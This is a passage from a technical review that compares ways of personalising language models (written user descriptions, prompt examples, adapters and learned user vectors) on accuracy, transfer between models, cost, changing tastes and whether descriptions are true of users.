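A method can predict choices well and still lead to poor answers. Chen and colleagues compared the three representations on generated text, using the simulated users from ELIX, Review and Roleplay. They adapted LoRe and PAL by turning each user's learned numbers into a single extra input token for the generator. GPT-4o compared each answer with the unpersonalised model's, and the table gives the win rates with 95% intervals.

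| Information about the user | Generator | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | Frozen | 49.3 ± 4.9 | 53.5 ± 5.4 | 35.3 ± 4.7 |
| POPI summary | Frozen | 63.8 ± 4.7 | 81.0 ± 4.3 | 55.4 ± 4.9 |
| Past choices | Fine-tuned | 56.1 ± 4.8 | 89.5 ± 3.4 | 38.7 ± 4.8 |
| LoRe | Fine-tuned | 51.0 ± 4.9 | 67.8 ± 5.1 | 65.3 ± 4.7 |
| PAL, version A | Fine-tuned | 51.3 ± 4.9 | 78.7 ± 4.5 | 28.4 ± 4.4 |
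| PAL, version B | Fine-tuned | 51.7 ± 4.9 | 78.4 ± 4.5 | 33.0 ± 4.6 |
| POPI summary | Fine-tuned | 64.0 ± 4.7 | 88.1 ± 3.6 | 70.1 ± 4.5 |

On ELIX and Review, POPI's summaries with a fine-tuned generator clearly beat the learned numbers. On Roleplay, they led LoRe by about five points, but the intervals overlap. LoRe beat POPI with a frozen generator on Roleplay, 65.3% to 55.4%, and those intervals do not overlap. Fine-tuning the generator probably doesn't explain all of LoRe's lead, because a generator fine-tuned on untrained summaries won only 53.5%.

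The Roleplay results also show that methods with similar prediction accuracy can differ widely in the answers they write. Chen and colleagues measured how often each method made the generator favour the user's preferred answer more than the unpersonalised model did. LoRe and both versions of PAL did so in about 67% of pairs, but LoRe's answers won 65% of comparisons and PAL's won about 30%. Across all methods and datasets, the two measures had a correlation of 0.80, so they usually agree, but a developer who chose a method on prediction alone would have had no reason to prefer LoRe to PAL.

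Each method had one training run, so the intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of test cases. A second run could change some of the smaller differences. LoRe may also be at a disadvantage with only four or eight pairs per user, because its accuracy rose steadily with more examples in the tests by Bose and colleagues.

On AlignX, which separates the kinds of user signal, the kind of signal made far more difference than the form in which the generator received it. When the signals were only past choices, a frozen generator moved towards the preferred answer 50.2% of the time with POPI's summaries and 49.3% with the raw choices, where 50% means no benefit. Fine-tuned generators reached 52.5% with the summaries and 56.0% with the raw choices. When the signals were demographic descriptions, fine-tuned generators reached 90.4% with the summaries and 92.5% with the raw descriptions.

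### How much a few more choices help

Ryan and colleagues gave SynthesizeMe between 2 and 15 of each Arena user's past pairs. With the 70B model, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points per pair, and five pairs were enough to beat a judge that had no user information. If the trend were the same for everyone, going from 5 pairs to 15 would add about 8 points.

But the users tested changed as the number of pairs grew, because each step included only users with at least that many pairs. A user with 15 past pairs must have made at least 21 choices in total, three times the Arena median, and such heavy users may be easier to predict. Testing the same users with progressively longer histories would remove this confound.

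Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, did keep the users fixed, although the users were invented. The study first separates two ways in which a description can fail. Let Δ be how much more the user values one answer than another. Let c be the true description of the user and ĉ the inferred one, and let a hat on Δ mark the model's estimate. Then

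|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the model's error even with the true description. The second is the change in its estimate when it reads the inferred description instead. Suppose Ruth values a short answer 2 points above a long one. With her true description, the model estimates a lead of 1.5. With an inferred description that wrongly says she prefers detail, it estimates −0.5. The total error is 2.5 points, of which 0.5 is present even with the true description and 2.0 comes from the wrong inference.

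GPT-4 Turbo made choices according to five written profiles, then inferred each profile from a small sample of those choices. A 7B reward model trained to use context like these profiles predicted the remaining choices.

| Past choices used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| 2 | 63.7% |
| 8 | 69.6% |
| 32 | 76.2% |
| True profile given | 80.3% |

Profiles inferred from two choices recovered 40% of the possible gain, and those inferred from 32 recovered 85%. The benefit varied widely between users. Two of the invented users had tastes that conflicted with the reward model's default assumptions, so without a profile it predicted their choices correctly only 31% and 37% of the time. Profiles inferred from 32 choices raised its accuracy to about 76% for both. For another user, accuracy rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%.

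Pitis and colleagues designed each pair of answers so that a stated criterion would favour one and a different criterion would favour the other. This makes each choice unusually informative, so real choices would probably reveal less about a user's preferences. The same language model both made the choices and inferred the profiles from them.

The reward model was 98.5% accurate when given a criterion written for the particular question, compared with 80.3% when given a profile meant to cover every question. This fits the advantage of question-specific personas in *P-GenRM*. However, the experimenters supplied the criteria in the 98.5% result, whereas a system serving Ruth would have to infer them.

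### How much a description keeps

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much information is lost when a description replaces the choices it is based on. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a profile of the values that might explain them. A 9-billion-parameter model then predicted that person's other ratings. The researchers fine-tuned this model separately for each kind of input, so that no representation was at a disadvantage because the model hadn't been trained to use it.

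The share of information that a profile keeps is

(L_none − L_profile) / (L_none − L_examples),

where each L is the prediction loss on new ratings: with no information about the person, with the profile, and with the past ratings themselves. If these losses were 0.90, 0.83 and 0.80, the profile would keep 0.07 / 0.10, or 70%.

Past ratings predicted users' choices best, followed by profiles and then demographics, except in an opinion survey where political affiliation was very informative. Profiles kept more than 70% of the benefit of past ratings on each of the four larger datasets. The 70B judge in PersonalRewardBench also predicted choices better from demonstrations than from personas, but the personas kept far less of the benefit than profiles did.

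The amount of data may explain some of that difference. The four datasets average about 40 to 400 ratings per person, while the median Arena user in PersonalRewardBench has seven pairs. Sorensen and colleagues also tested PRISM, but their version had fewer than six ratings per person and 8,000 in total, and they warn that its results are noisy.

The tasks also differed. In three of the datasets, people judged whether comments were toxic or hateful, or answered survey questions, so their values mattered more directly than they do in a choice between two explanations of heat pumps. In the fourth, ValuePrism, each rater is a written value, right or duty rather than a person, so an accurate written profile of each rater is guaranteed to exist.

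Sorensen and colleagues then tested how well a few shared profiles could replace individual ones, which bears on PAL and LoRe's assumption that a few basic tastes are enough. Assigning each person to one of two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity judgements and 51% of that about survey opinions. Eight profiles did about as well as a separate one for each person. On hate speech and ValuePrism, shared profiles kept much less. A few profiles therefore seem adequate for some disagreements but too coarse for others, and nobody has established which is true of Ruth's taste in explanations.

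### Examples against adapters

A more recent comparison, from September 2026, sets examples in the prompt against adapters. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, used Llama 3.1 8B and gave each method one to eight past interactions per user. Their own method, LatentPersonal, trains one adapter for all users and inserts a short vector z_u for each user between its two factors:

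W_u = W_0 + B diag(z_u) A.

The term diag(z_u) strengthens or weakens each direction in the shared adapter. An encoder computes z_u from the user's interactions, so the model needs no fine-tuning for a new user.

The study scored the text the models wrote, not how well they predicted users' choices. The table gives the study's personalisation scores on PRISM, where the model with no user information scored 4.18.

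| Method | 1 interaction | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 4.11 | 4.71 | 4.82 | 5.84 |
| Separate adapter for each user | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| LatentPersonal | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.30 | 5.79 |

Prompting with one example was no better than having no information. With eight examples, prompting scored highest of the five methods tested, and fitting a separate adapter scored lowest. On HiCUPID, a benchmark of conversations with a personal assistant, LatentPersonal scored 5.95 to prompting's 3.85 with one interaction, and 6.24 to 5.52 with eight. On the other two datasets, the two methods scored within 0.1 of each other with eight interactions. The main results have no confidence intervals, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence of a difference.

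On HiCUPID, Chen, Zhu and colleagues replaced a user's vector with somebody else's or with the population's average, a control that many studies lack. Performance fell in both cases, so the vectors must contain information specific to the user. The comparison with adapters did not include descriptions written by a model. In a separate test, preference descriptions written by people improved the frozen model's answers, but that does not show how well a system could infer such descriptions from one to eight interactions.

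### Do the test users decide the winner?

One objection to much of this evidence is that the way experimenters build their simulated users favours one representation over another. The preferences in ELIX, Review and Roleplay come from written personas, so a text that explains each user's choices is known to exist. GPT-4o then judges the answers using the same persona. The profiles in the study by Pitis and colleagues have the same advantage. PersonalLLM's users are instead weighted mixtures of reward models, which is the form of user that LoRe assumes.

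The objection is persuasive for ELIX. A phrase such as "explain this for a child" fully describes an ELIX user, but real people can't be summed up so easily. Still, descriptions don't always predict best, even when users are created from written personas. All of Roleplay's users are, yet LoRe beat POPI's summaries with a frozen generator there. Chen and colleagues attribute POPI's weak results to the preference signals it was given. Eight choices on scattered topics reveal little of a long persona, so the system may be unable to recover the description even when a perfect one exists.

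There is less evidence for the other half of the objection. LoRe did very well on PersonalLLM's users, but none of these comparisons tested a written description on the same users. A description might do better than the formula suggests. With the settings that Zollo and colleagues used, a single reward model receives most of a typical user's weight. If that model's scores followed a recognisable pattern, such as favouring long and cautious answers, a sentence could describe much of it.

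An inexpensive experiment could measure how much the way simulated users are built favours one method over another. Researchers would build one group of users from personas and another from mixtures of reward models, and have both groups choose between the same answers. They would then test how well a description, demonstrations and learned numbers predict each group's choices. If the ranking of the methods reversed between the groups, the way the users were built would be determining which method predicts best.

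PersonalRewardBench avoids the problem because its users are real, and neither written descriptions nor numerical representations consistently do better on it. The ranking of untrained judges and numerical methods changes with the dataset and model size. The best results come from a trained judge that writes a description, but it also learned from many other users. These differences seem to depend at least as much on training as on whether the user is represented by words or numbers.

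### What better data would look like

PersonalRewardBench's Arena test is too small to separate methods that are only a few points apart. Suppose two methods make different predictions on 20% of pairs. With 284 independent pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of √(0.2 / 284), or 2.7 points, so a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap would require about 3,900 pairs, and more if many came from the same users.

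A comparison of these methods would also need many choices from each person. Ryan and colleagues' users typically had fewer than 25 pairs, and the researchers wrote in 2025 that academics had no large collection of real users' choices over hundreds of conversations. With such data, researchers could test each method on the same person's first 5, 20 and 100 choices. A one-paragraph description may stop improving early, while a method that learns numbers from the choices can keep adjusting them, so the best method for a new user may not be the best for someone with a long history.

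Participants should judge some pairs twice to show how predictable their choices are. Some pairs should differ in only one feature, so that Ruth's dislike of bullet points can be distinguished from her wish for brevity. Every method should start from the same base model and learn from the same group of other users. The comparison should include an unpersonalised model trained on that group, since this has been the hardest baseline to beat. It should also include a condition in which each method receives another person's choices instead of the user's own.

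The same participants should then choose between new answers personalised by each method, without knowing which method produced which answer. This would test writing as well as prediction, and the participants' choices would replace both the invented personas and the judges that read them.

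## Moving a description between models, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues claim that written descriptions can be moved between models, which is valuable because developers replace their models often. But a new model may respond differently to the same description, and learned numbers have proved easier to move than Chen and colleagues suggest.

### Prompts that one model writes and another reads

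Ryan and colleagues tested transfer by having one model run the whole SynthesizeMe procedure and another use the resulting prompt to predict the user's choices. Successful transfer would let a developer pay for a large model once to write the prompt and use a cheaper one for daily predictions, or do the reverse. On PRISM, prompts transferred well between models above 3 billion parameters, and accuracy depended mainly on the model using the prompt. GPT-4o-mini used the prompts best, and its accuracy improved even with those written by the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B. On Arena, however, Llama 70B's accuracy depended heavily on which model had written its prompt.

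These prompts contain both a persona and some of the user's own choices. A 70B judge did as well with the choices alone as with both, so the choices may account for much of the benefit that transferred. Testing the persona alone would settle this.

SynthesizeMe helped in 12 of 14 comparisons across seven Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because each model seems to have written its own personas, as the ten versions for user1118 suggest. The results show that the procedure works with many models, but not that a persona written by one model will work with another.

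One possible explanation for the two failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on Arena, is that Google tuned these models on Arena data, as the researchers suspect. Without user information, both models scored at least four points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena but slightly lower on PRISM, which fits this explanation. Another possibility is that stronger models need the prompt less. The PLUS experiments give this some support, since summaries that helped GPT-4o made no difference to the later GPT-4.1. On PRISM, though, SynthesizeMe raised the two Gemini 2.5 models' accuracy by 1.7 and 1.3 points, more than the 0.8 points it added for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

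Chance could also explain the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of 1.8 points amounts to 10 of 568 judgements, and Flash's loss amounts to three. The researchers ran each test on these models only once.

### Trained summaries on eight other generators

Chen and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They gave summaries from POPI's 3-billion-parameter writer to eight frozen models that were not used to train the writer, including Mistral Large, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o compared each model's personalised answers with the same model's ordinary answers. The table shows average win rates across the eight models.

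| Information about the user | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | 63.1% | 62.9% | 43.0% |
| Summary by the untrained writer | 55.8% | 54.3% | 47.6% |
| Summary by POPI | 70.8% | 79.9% | 52.6% |

On Review, POPI's summaries beat both alternatives on every generator. On ELIX, they also beat summaries from an untrained 90-billion-parameter Llama, which averaged 64.0%. The three Llama generators, from the same family as the model used in training, gained less on ELIX than the other five. This is some evidence that the writer had not just learned phrases that suit Llama models.

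POPI's lead on ELIX over giving the generator the user's past choices depends heavily on the weakest generator. A 1-billion-parameter Llama won only 27% of comparisons when given the choices, probably because it could not handle so much text. Excluding that model, POPI's average lead falls from 7.7 points to 3.7. DeepSeek-R1 did better with the choices (79.4%) than with POPI's summaries (70.9%), and Claude 4 Sonnet did about equally well with either. A summary written by a small model may therefore leave out details that a capable generator could use.

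The roleplay average combines very different results across generators. POPI's summaries won 63% of comparisons with DeepSeek-R1 but only 38% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues again attribute this to the eight scattered choices that each user supplied. Putting these choices in the prompt can distract the generator, and a summary can filter out the distractions but cannot add information that the choices lack.

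That explanation fits the Llama models but not the two Mistral models, which won 67% and 70% of comparisons with the raw choices and only 48% and 58% with POPI's summaries. The choices must have contained something these models could use, although it may have been examples of good answers rather than information about the user. Claude 4 Sonnet did worse with every kind of information than with none, and won only 14% of comparisons when given the choices. It may have treated old topics as relevant to new questions.

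Neither research team tested a model released in 2026. Newer models might make better use of a good description, but the PairPref results suggest they might also apply a poor one too readily.

### The same words can have different effects

A more recent study measured how far a persona's effect on one model predicts its effect on another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, gave open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of prompts that differed in a single attribute, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. They measured how much the change shifted the model between two answers, A and B:

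d = z(q, P_1) − z(q, P_2), where z = log p(A) − log p(B).

Here q is the question, and P_1 and P_2 are the two persona prompts. If y is the actual shift in one model and ŷ is the shift predicted from another, the quality of the predictions is

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy².

Q² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting that personas have no effect. For example, if the actual shifts are 2 and −1 and the predictions are 1 and −1, Q² is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Predictions from one model to another had a median Q² of 0.47, so some of a persona's effect carries over, but about half of the squared variation remains unexplained.

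The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt was reworded, a pattern fitted to the new wording predicted effects better than the old pattern in all six models tested. A developer who moves Ruth's description into a new prompt template should therefore test it again, even if the model stays the same. Changing only the worked examples often hurt the predictions less.

Zhou and colleagues studied how models imitate kinds of people, which is different from following a user's taste in answers. *Profile-LLM* (2025), a study of prompts that give a model a personality, found a similar limit. Prompts optimised on one model worked less well on smaller models of the same series, and they lowered the score of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. Prompts optimised separately for each model did not show this decline with size.

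### Learned numbers can move too

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, moved learned user vectors from one model to another. Their vectors are soft prompts, which a system inserts into the input in place of a word's vector. The method, PUMA, trains one network Φ to translate every user's old vector p_u into a vector for the new model:

p′_u = Φ(p_u).

Training adjusts Φ so that the translated vectors predict users' behaviour well, while the new model and the old vectors stay fixed. The tasks were predicting ratings of films and local businesses, and clicks on news stories.

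When the researchers moved about 30,000 Amazon users from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 3-billion-parameter one, the translated vectors had a typical error of 0.914 stars, compared with 0.941 for vectors retrained from scratch. Training Φ on only 2,000 well-chosen users gave an error of 0.932 and took 0.48 hours instead of 24. After a chain of moves through five models from different families, the error was 0.928.

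Some of this success probably comes from Φ learning the task. On the news data, the model's score for ranking stories for each user rose from 0.531 with the old vectors to 0.655 after translation, where 0.5 is chance. Φ has 88 million parameters and may have learned which stories people generally click. The published comparisons do not include a translation of another user's vector, which would separate general learning from information about the user.

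PUMA still weakens the claim that learned numbers become obsolete when their model is replaced. Its main disadvantages are that, unlike a written description, it requires a developer to collect behaviour data and train Φ for each new model, and to be able to insert vectors into that model.

LoRe's weights can also work with a new generator because they belong to a separate reward model, which can choose among answers from any generator.

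A developer who has kept Ruth's choices can recompute any representation from them. Portability therefore matters most when the developer has deleted the choices or when Ruth wants to take her preferences to another company's model.

### What each request costs

On ELIX, four past choices take up about 3,175 tokens, or roughly 800 each. Suppose that Ruth asks 20 questions a day for a year, and that a model charges an assumed $2 per million input tokens. The user information alone then costs:

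| Information in each prompt | Tokens per request | Tokens per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | 3,175 | 23.2 million | $46 |
| Untrained summary | 536 | 3.9 million | $7.83 |
| POPI summary | 53 | 0.4 million | $0.77 |

The saving is small for one person, but for a million users the cost falls from about $46 million a year to less than $1 million. The model that writes the summary must read the 3,175 tokens once, so if both models have the same price per token, the summary saves money from the second request onwards. It saves nothing when the original signals are already brief. On AlignX, POPI's summaries were longer than the demographic descriptions they summarised, which averaged 105 tokens.

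SynthesizeMe uses far more tokens in its one-off setup. The roughly 300 model calls in the earlier example are 220 guesses about training pairs and 80 predictions of validation choices. If each pair takes 800 tokens, the model reads 176,000 tokens to make the guesses. If each validation prompt also contains five examples, it reads another 384,000 to make the predictions. The total is about 560,000 tokens, roughly the same as 176 requests with four past choices in the prompt. The finished prompt still contains examples, so later requests aren't much shorter unless the developer keeps only the persona.

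Prompt caching reduces the cost of long prompts. A model computes intermediate numbers for each token it reads, and a provider can store these and charge less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and every request uses the cache, the yearly cost of including Ruth's past choices in her prompts falls from $46 to about $5. Caching can save at most 70 cents on the POPI summary.

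Caching helps only if Ruth returns before the provider deletes the stored numbers, which take up a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 131,072 bytes per token, or 416 megabytes for the past choices and 7 megabytes for the POPI summary. Caching also works better with a fixed set of examples than with retrieval, which may choose different examples for each question.

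### What it costs to store a user

For Llama 3.1 8B, suppose an adapter changes two matrices in each of the 32 layers, the query matrix (4,096 by 4,096) and the value matrix (4,096 by 1,024). At rank r, the number of parameters is

32 × r × [(4,096 + 4,096) + (4,096 + 1,024)] = 425,984r.

Rank 8 gives 3.4 million parameters, and rank 64, which Ryan and colleagues used for their shared reward model, gives 27.3 million. The table assumes two bytes per number and four one-byte characters per token.

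| Representation | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 64 | 54.5 MB | 54.5 TB |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 6.8 MB | 6.8 TB |
| Four past choices | 13 KB | 13 GB |
| One input vector of 4,096 numbers | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| POPI summary | 212 bytes | 0.2 GB |
| Ten prototype weights | 20 bytes | 0.02 GB |

A rank-8 adapter is about 32,000 times the size of the summary, so storage is a fair objection to giving each user an adapter. This objection doesn't apply to PAL or LoRe, because their per-user weights take up less space than the summary. Both also require storing a shared reward model or prototypes, but only once for all users. POPI likewise requires storing a shared writer model.

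The time needed to fit an adapter is a weaker objection when users have little data. In tests on one A100 GPU, Chen, Zhu and colleagues fitted a user's adapter to between one and eight interactions in about 0.37 seconds. At that rate, fitting adapters for a million users would take one GPU about 103 hours. LatentPersonal, which computes a short vector instead, took 0.02 to 0.07 seconds. Longer histories would take longer to fit, and a service would still have to load the right adapter for each request.

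### When Ruth's tastes change

If Ruth says she now wants more detail, the system can replace one line of her description. A system that stores only weights needs some way to turn her statement into numbers, or must wait for her to make new choices.

Inferring a change in her preferences from her choices is harder for either kind of system. If someone departs from a settled preference in one choice out of five, a model that rewrites the description after every surprising choice will often replace a correct description with a wrong one.

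Numbers make this trade-off easier to control. In the earlier example with a brief and a thorough prototype, each short choice multiplied the odds that Ruth was a brief user by four, and each long choice divided them by four. If she makes 100 choices as a brief user and then becomes a thorough one, the system will need about another 100 before it considers the two equally likely. A developer can speed this up by shrinking the old evidence before adding each new choice:

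L ← λL ± log 4.

Here L is the logarithm of the odds, λ is between 0 and 1, and the sign is positive for a short choice. With λ = 0.9, L averages about 8.3 while Ruth reliably prefers short answers. Once her taste changes, the average after t choices is 8.3 × (2 × 0.9^t − 1), which falls below zero after about seven choices. The disadvantage is that the system now relies mainly on her last ten or so choices, even when her taste is stable.

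Adding Ruth's latest choice to the prompt is simpler. If the system puts it after the older examples, the provider can still use the cache for everything before it, whereas editing a description near the start invalidates the cache for everything after the edit. But the older examples now contradict the new one, so the system has to remove them or show their dates. A retriever that searches by subject may also return an outdated choice.

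SynthesizeMe is particularly weak here because it writes the persona from the user's older choices and uses the newer ones for validation. If Ruth's taste has changed recently, validation can affect which of her older choices the persona is based on, but the persona will still lack the evidence in her newer ones. Updating the persona properly means moving the newer choices into the training pairs and running the trials again.

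The published results give little direct evidence about which approach best handles changing preferences. Chen and colleagues leave the problem to future work. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of preferences that users reveal indirectly over long histories. As the number of interactions rose from one to eight, the personalisation score rose from 4.87 to 6.39 for examples in the prompt and from 6.14 to 6.42 for LatentPersonal. These scores show the value of more evidence, but not whether either method stops following a preference that the user has abandoned. On another benchmark, each additional interaction moved LatentPersonal's vector less than the one before, which is desirable when preferences are stable but could slow the method's response when they change.

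### When tastes differ by topic

If Ruth wants a long answer about Roman history, her taste may depend on the subject rather than have changed. A description can include this condition in a few words ("brief for practical questions, detailed for history"). Fixed prototype weights cannot express this condition, although the version of PAL whose prototypes depend on the prompt can. Ignoring the subject can make results worse, as in the CIPHER experiments, where using a single description for all documents did worse than using none.

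A system can also write a new description for each question. In the *P-GenRM* tests, these descriptions predicted choices better than SynthesizeMe's fixed personas. With untrained judges, the gain was larger on PRISM (3.6 points with an 8B model and 3.4 with a 70B one) than on Arena (1.1 and 2.4).

POPI's version for individual questions raised the average win rate across the eight generators on ELIX only from 70.8% to 72.1%. Nearly all the improvement came from DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the 90-billion-parameter Llama, while the other five did slightly worse. This version also loses most of the token savings, because the writer has to read the 3,175 tokens of past choices for every question before the generator reads the 111-token summary. The writer is small, so this may still take less compute than giving the choices to a large generator. Storing several descriptions and choosing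 among them, as the presenter of the Mindstone talk suggested, would take less compute.

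## Whether a readable description is true of the user

Supporters of written descriptions often call them interpretable. Ryan and colleagues, for example, call a SynthesizeMe persona "far more interpretable" than the user embeddings in VPL or PAL. "Interpretable" can mean that a person can read the description, that it is true of the user, or that it is what changes the model's output. A person can read a description that is false, or one that is true but has no effect on the model's answers.

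### Readable, true and used

Suppose Ruth wants everyday words and doesn't care about length, but her stored description is "prefers short answers", and the shorter answer is the plainer one in 80% of pairs. If Ruth chooses against her real taste one time in five, as the first section's rough estimate suggests people do, a true description would predict 80% of her choices. The false one would still predict 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is higher than any prompted SynthesizeMe judge scored in the tests by Ryan and colleagues.

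A short history may not reveal the mistake, because the two descriptions make different predictions only when the shorter answer is the more technical one. If Ruth has made seven choices, there is a 21% chance (0.8⁷) that none of them involved such a pair. The mistake matters more when the model writes answers for her. If she asks about a tenancy agreement, it may give her four sentences of legal terms, which fits the description but isn't what she wants.

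A true description may also have little effect. In the PersonalRewardBench tests, adding a persona to a user's demonstrations left the 70B judge's accuracy on Arena unchanged, which suggests that the judge relied mainly on the demonstrations. Someone who read the persona to explain a prediction could easily be misled. A better test is to change one line, such as "likes everyday words" to "likes technical terms", and see whether the output changes.

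### What PRISM users said they wanted

Ryan and colleagues tested whether their personas were true of the users. When people joined PRISM, they wrote one or two sentences about what they most wanted from a language model. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. As a control, they had it compare personas with the statements of randomly selected users.

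Personas written by the 3B model matched their own users' statements 26.5% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the 8B model and 56.1% for the 70B model. For the two larger models, random pairs matched 46% to 47% of the time. The difference from random pairing was statistically significant only for the 70B model.

An excess of about ten points means that a persona would often have suited a stranger almost as well. If a user is equally likely to see their own persona or somebody else's, a strong match raises the probability that the persona is theirs only from 50% to 55% (56.1 / (56.1 + 46.5)). If we instead assume that some personas contain something distinctive that the judge always recognises, and that the rest match at the random rate, only about 18% of the 70B model's personas are distinctive.

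Random pairs probably match so often because many personas describe common wishes. When Ryan and colleagues clustered their Arena personas, the largest groups were "Analytical Depth" (93 personas), "Structured Information" (82) and "Curious Learner" (79). Only 8 personas were about humour. A persona that mentions accuracy and clear structure may be true of Ruth, but it is also true of most other people who use an assistant.

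The results suggest that personas from the 70B model contain some information about the particular user, which is a weaker claim than Ryan and colleagues' conclusion that the personas overlap reasonably well with users' actual preferences. The real overlap could be larger than the test suggests, because random mistakes by the judge would narrow the gap between real and random pairs. Two sentences also leave a lot out, so if Ruth had written only about accuracy, a persona that correctly described her dislike of jargon might not have counted as a match.

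### Fluent text and useful falsehoods

Reinforcement learning can produce strings that affect a model but mean nothing to a person, so Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in POPI's summaries on ELIX. Of the tokens in the trained summaries, 99.8% were among the 50,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English, compared with 98.8% for the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of published texts. The summaries also contained no strings of random consonants, no words with a character repeated three times and no words longer than 30 characters.

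This is good evidence that the summaries consist of ordinary English words, but not that they are true. The test would give the same result if someone shuffled the words in every summary or swapped the summaries between users. The Roleplay summary that listed what an assistant can do and contained nothing about the user would probably pass too.

POPI's training does not check whether a summary is true either. The reward depends on how far the summary moves the generator towards the answer the user chose, so a false summary can get a higher reward than a true one. Suppose Ruth is an engineer who likes plain words. The summary "is an engineer who likes plain words" might still make the generator give some weight to technical terms, so that its margin in favour of the plain answer increases by only 4. The false summary "is ten years old" might increase it by 10. With β = 0.1, the losses are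 0.513 for the true summary and 0.313 for the false one, so training would make the false one more probable.

Splitting POPI's loss into generator error and mutual information points to the same problem. Mutual information depends on which users get which summaries, not on what the words mean. If the writer swapped "child" and "expert" in every summary, the summaries would contain exactly as much information about users' choices as before. A frozen generator would still respond to the words' normal meanings, which would raise the loss, but a generator fine-tuned on the swapped summaries could learn the new meanings. Freezing the generator would not prevent a false description such as "is ten years old", though, because that description relies on the words' normal meanings.

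Training on predictions can also make a description more accurate. In one example from Review, POPI's trained summary recovered the user's preference for positive reviews, while the untrained summary described the qualities of any well-written review. Chen and colleagues do not report how often training introduces false statements. A developer could reduce that risk by having the writer describe the answers a user prefers instead of the user. "Likes explanations simple enough for a ten-year-old" would have much the same effect as the false claim about Ruth's age, and would be roughly true.

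### How often models go beyond the evidence

Models readily make unsupported claims about people when a task encourages them to. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users. The models then did tasks such as choosing the user a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7 checked every claim about the user against the three facts, allowing one step of common-sense inference, and classed 35% to 49% of claims as unsupported, depending on the model. A human annotator agreed with Claude's classification for 95% of a sample of 400 claims.

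These rates probably overstate the problem for preference descriptions. Describing an apartment from three facts about a person's job and hobbies requires inventing details, and 59% of claims in that task lacked support, compared with 27% for gifts. The judge also counted claims as unsupported even when they happened to agree with the user's hidden profile.

ChatGPT's saved memories of real users stay closer to the evidence. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from donated chat histories. GPT-4o rated 77% of them as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose because GPT-4o could not see files that the user had uploaded. Others arose because ChatGPT had inferred a preference from a request. For example, after one user asked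 for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", although the user could have been choosing music for someone else.

A memory can also match the conversation and still be false. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that infers things about people from their ChatGPT histories, and asked 18 regular users to rate 215 inferences about themselves. The users rated 77% as accurate and 7% as neutral, leaving about 16% that they thought were wrong. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. In another, the tool inferred a habit from a single request. The inferences were not a random sample, because participants chose half of them and the tool chose the other half for their sensitivity.

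### Can users correct the description?

Supporters of written descriptions can reply that users can at least correct any mistakes. This argument is older than personalised assistants. According to *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), Radlinski and colleagues proposed in 2022 that recommender systems should use "scrutable" profiles, which people can read and edit. Users could then correct the system's errors, protect their privacy and control how it represents their tastes. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that recommenders based on written profiles are usually about as accurate as other systems, but that their main intended benefit is that users can inspect the profiles. Chen and colleagues make a similar case for POPI's summaries.

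The major assistants now offer some of this control. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes settings in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that let users turn memory off, inspect and remove what the assistant has retained, or start a temporary chat that does not add to memory. On a help page from about February 2026, OpenAI tells users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers" (quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, 2026).

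Ruth can correct a false line in her description only if she looks at it, recognises the mistake and edits it, and the model then follows the edit. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, only 24% of mistakes would be corrected. Nobody has measured all four rates together, but there is some evidence about each.

Ruth may not look because she may not know that the assistant has saved anything. Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the memories in their data, though this count may miss some requests because it relied on words such as "remember" and "save". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports 4.6% of 7,051 updates. Dash and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation does disclose that ChatGPT may save details "without you needing to ask". Neither study measured how often people open their memory settings. People may be willing to look if an assistant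 makes it easy. The participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were generally more curious than upset about the inferences, although they were being paid to take part in a 90-minute session.

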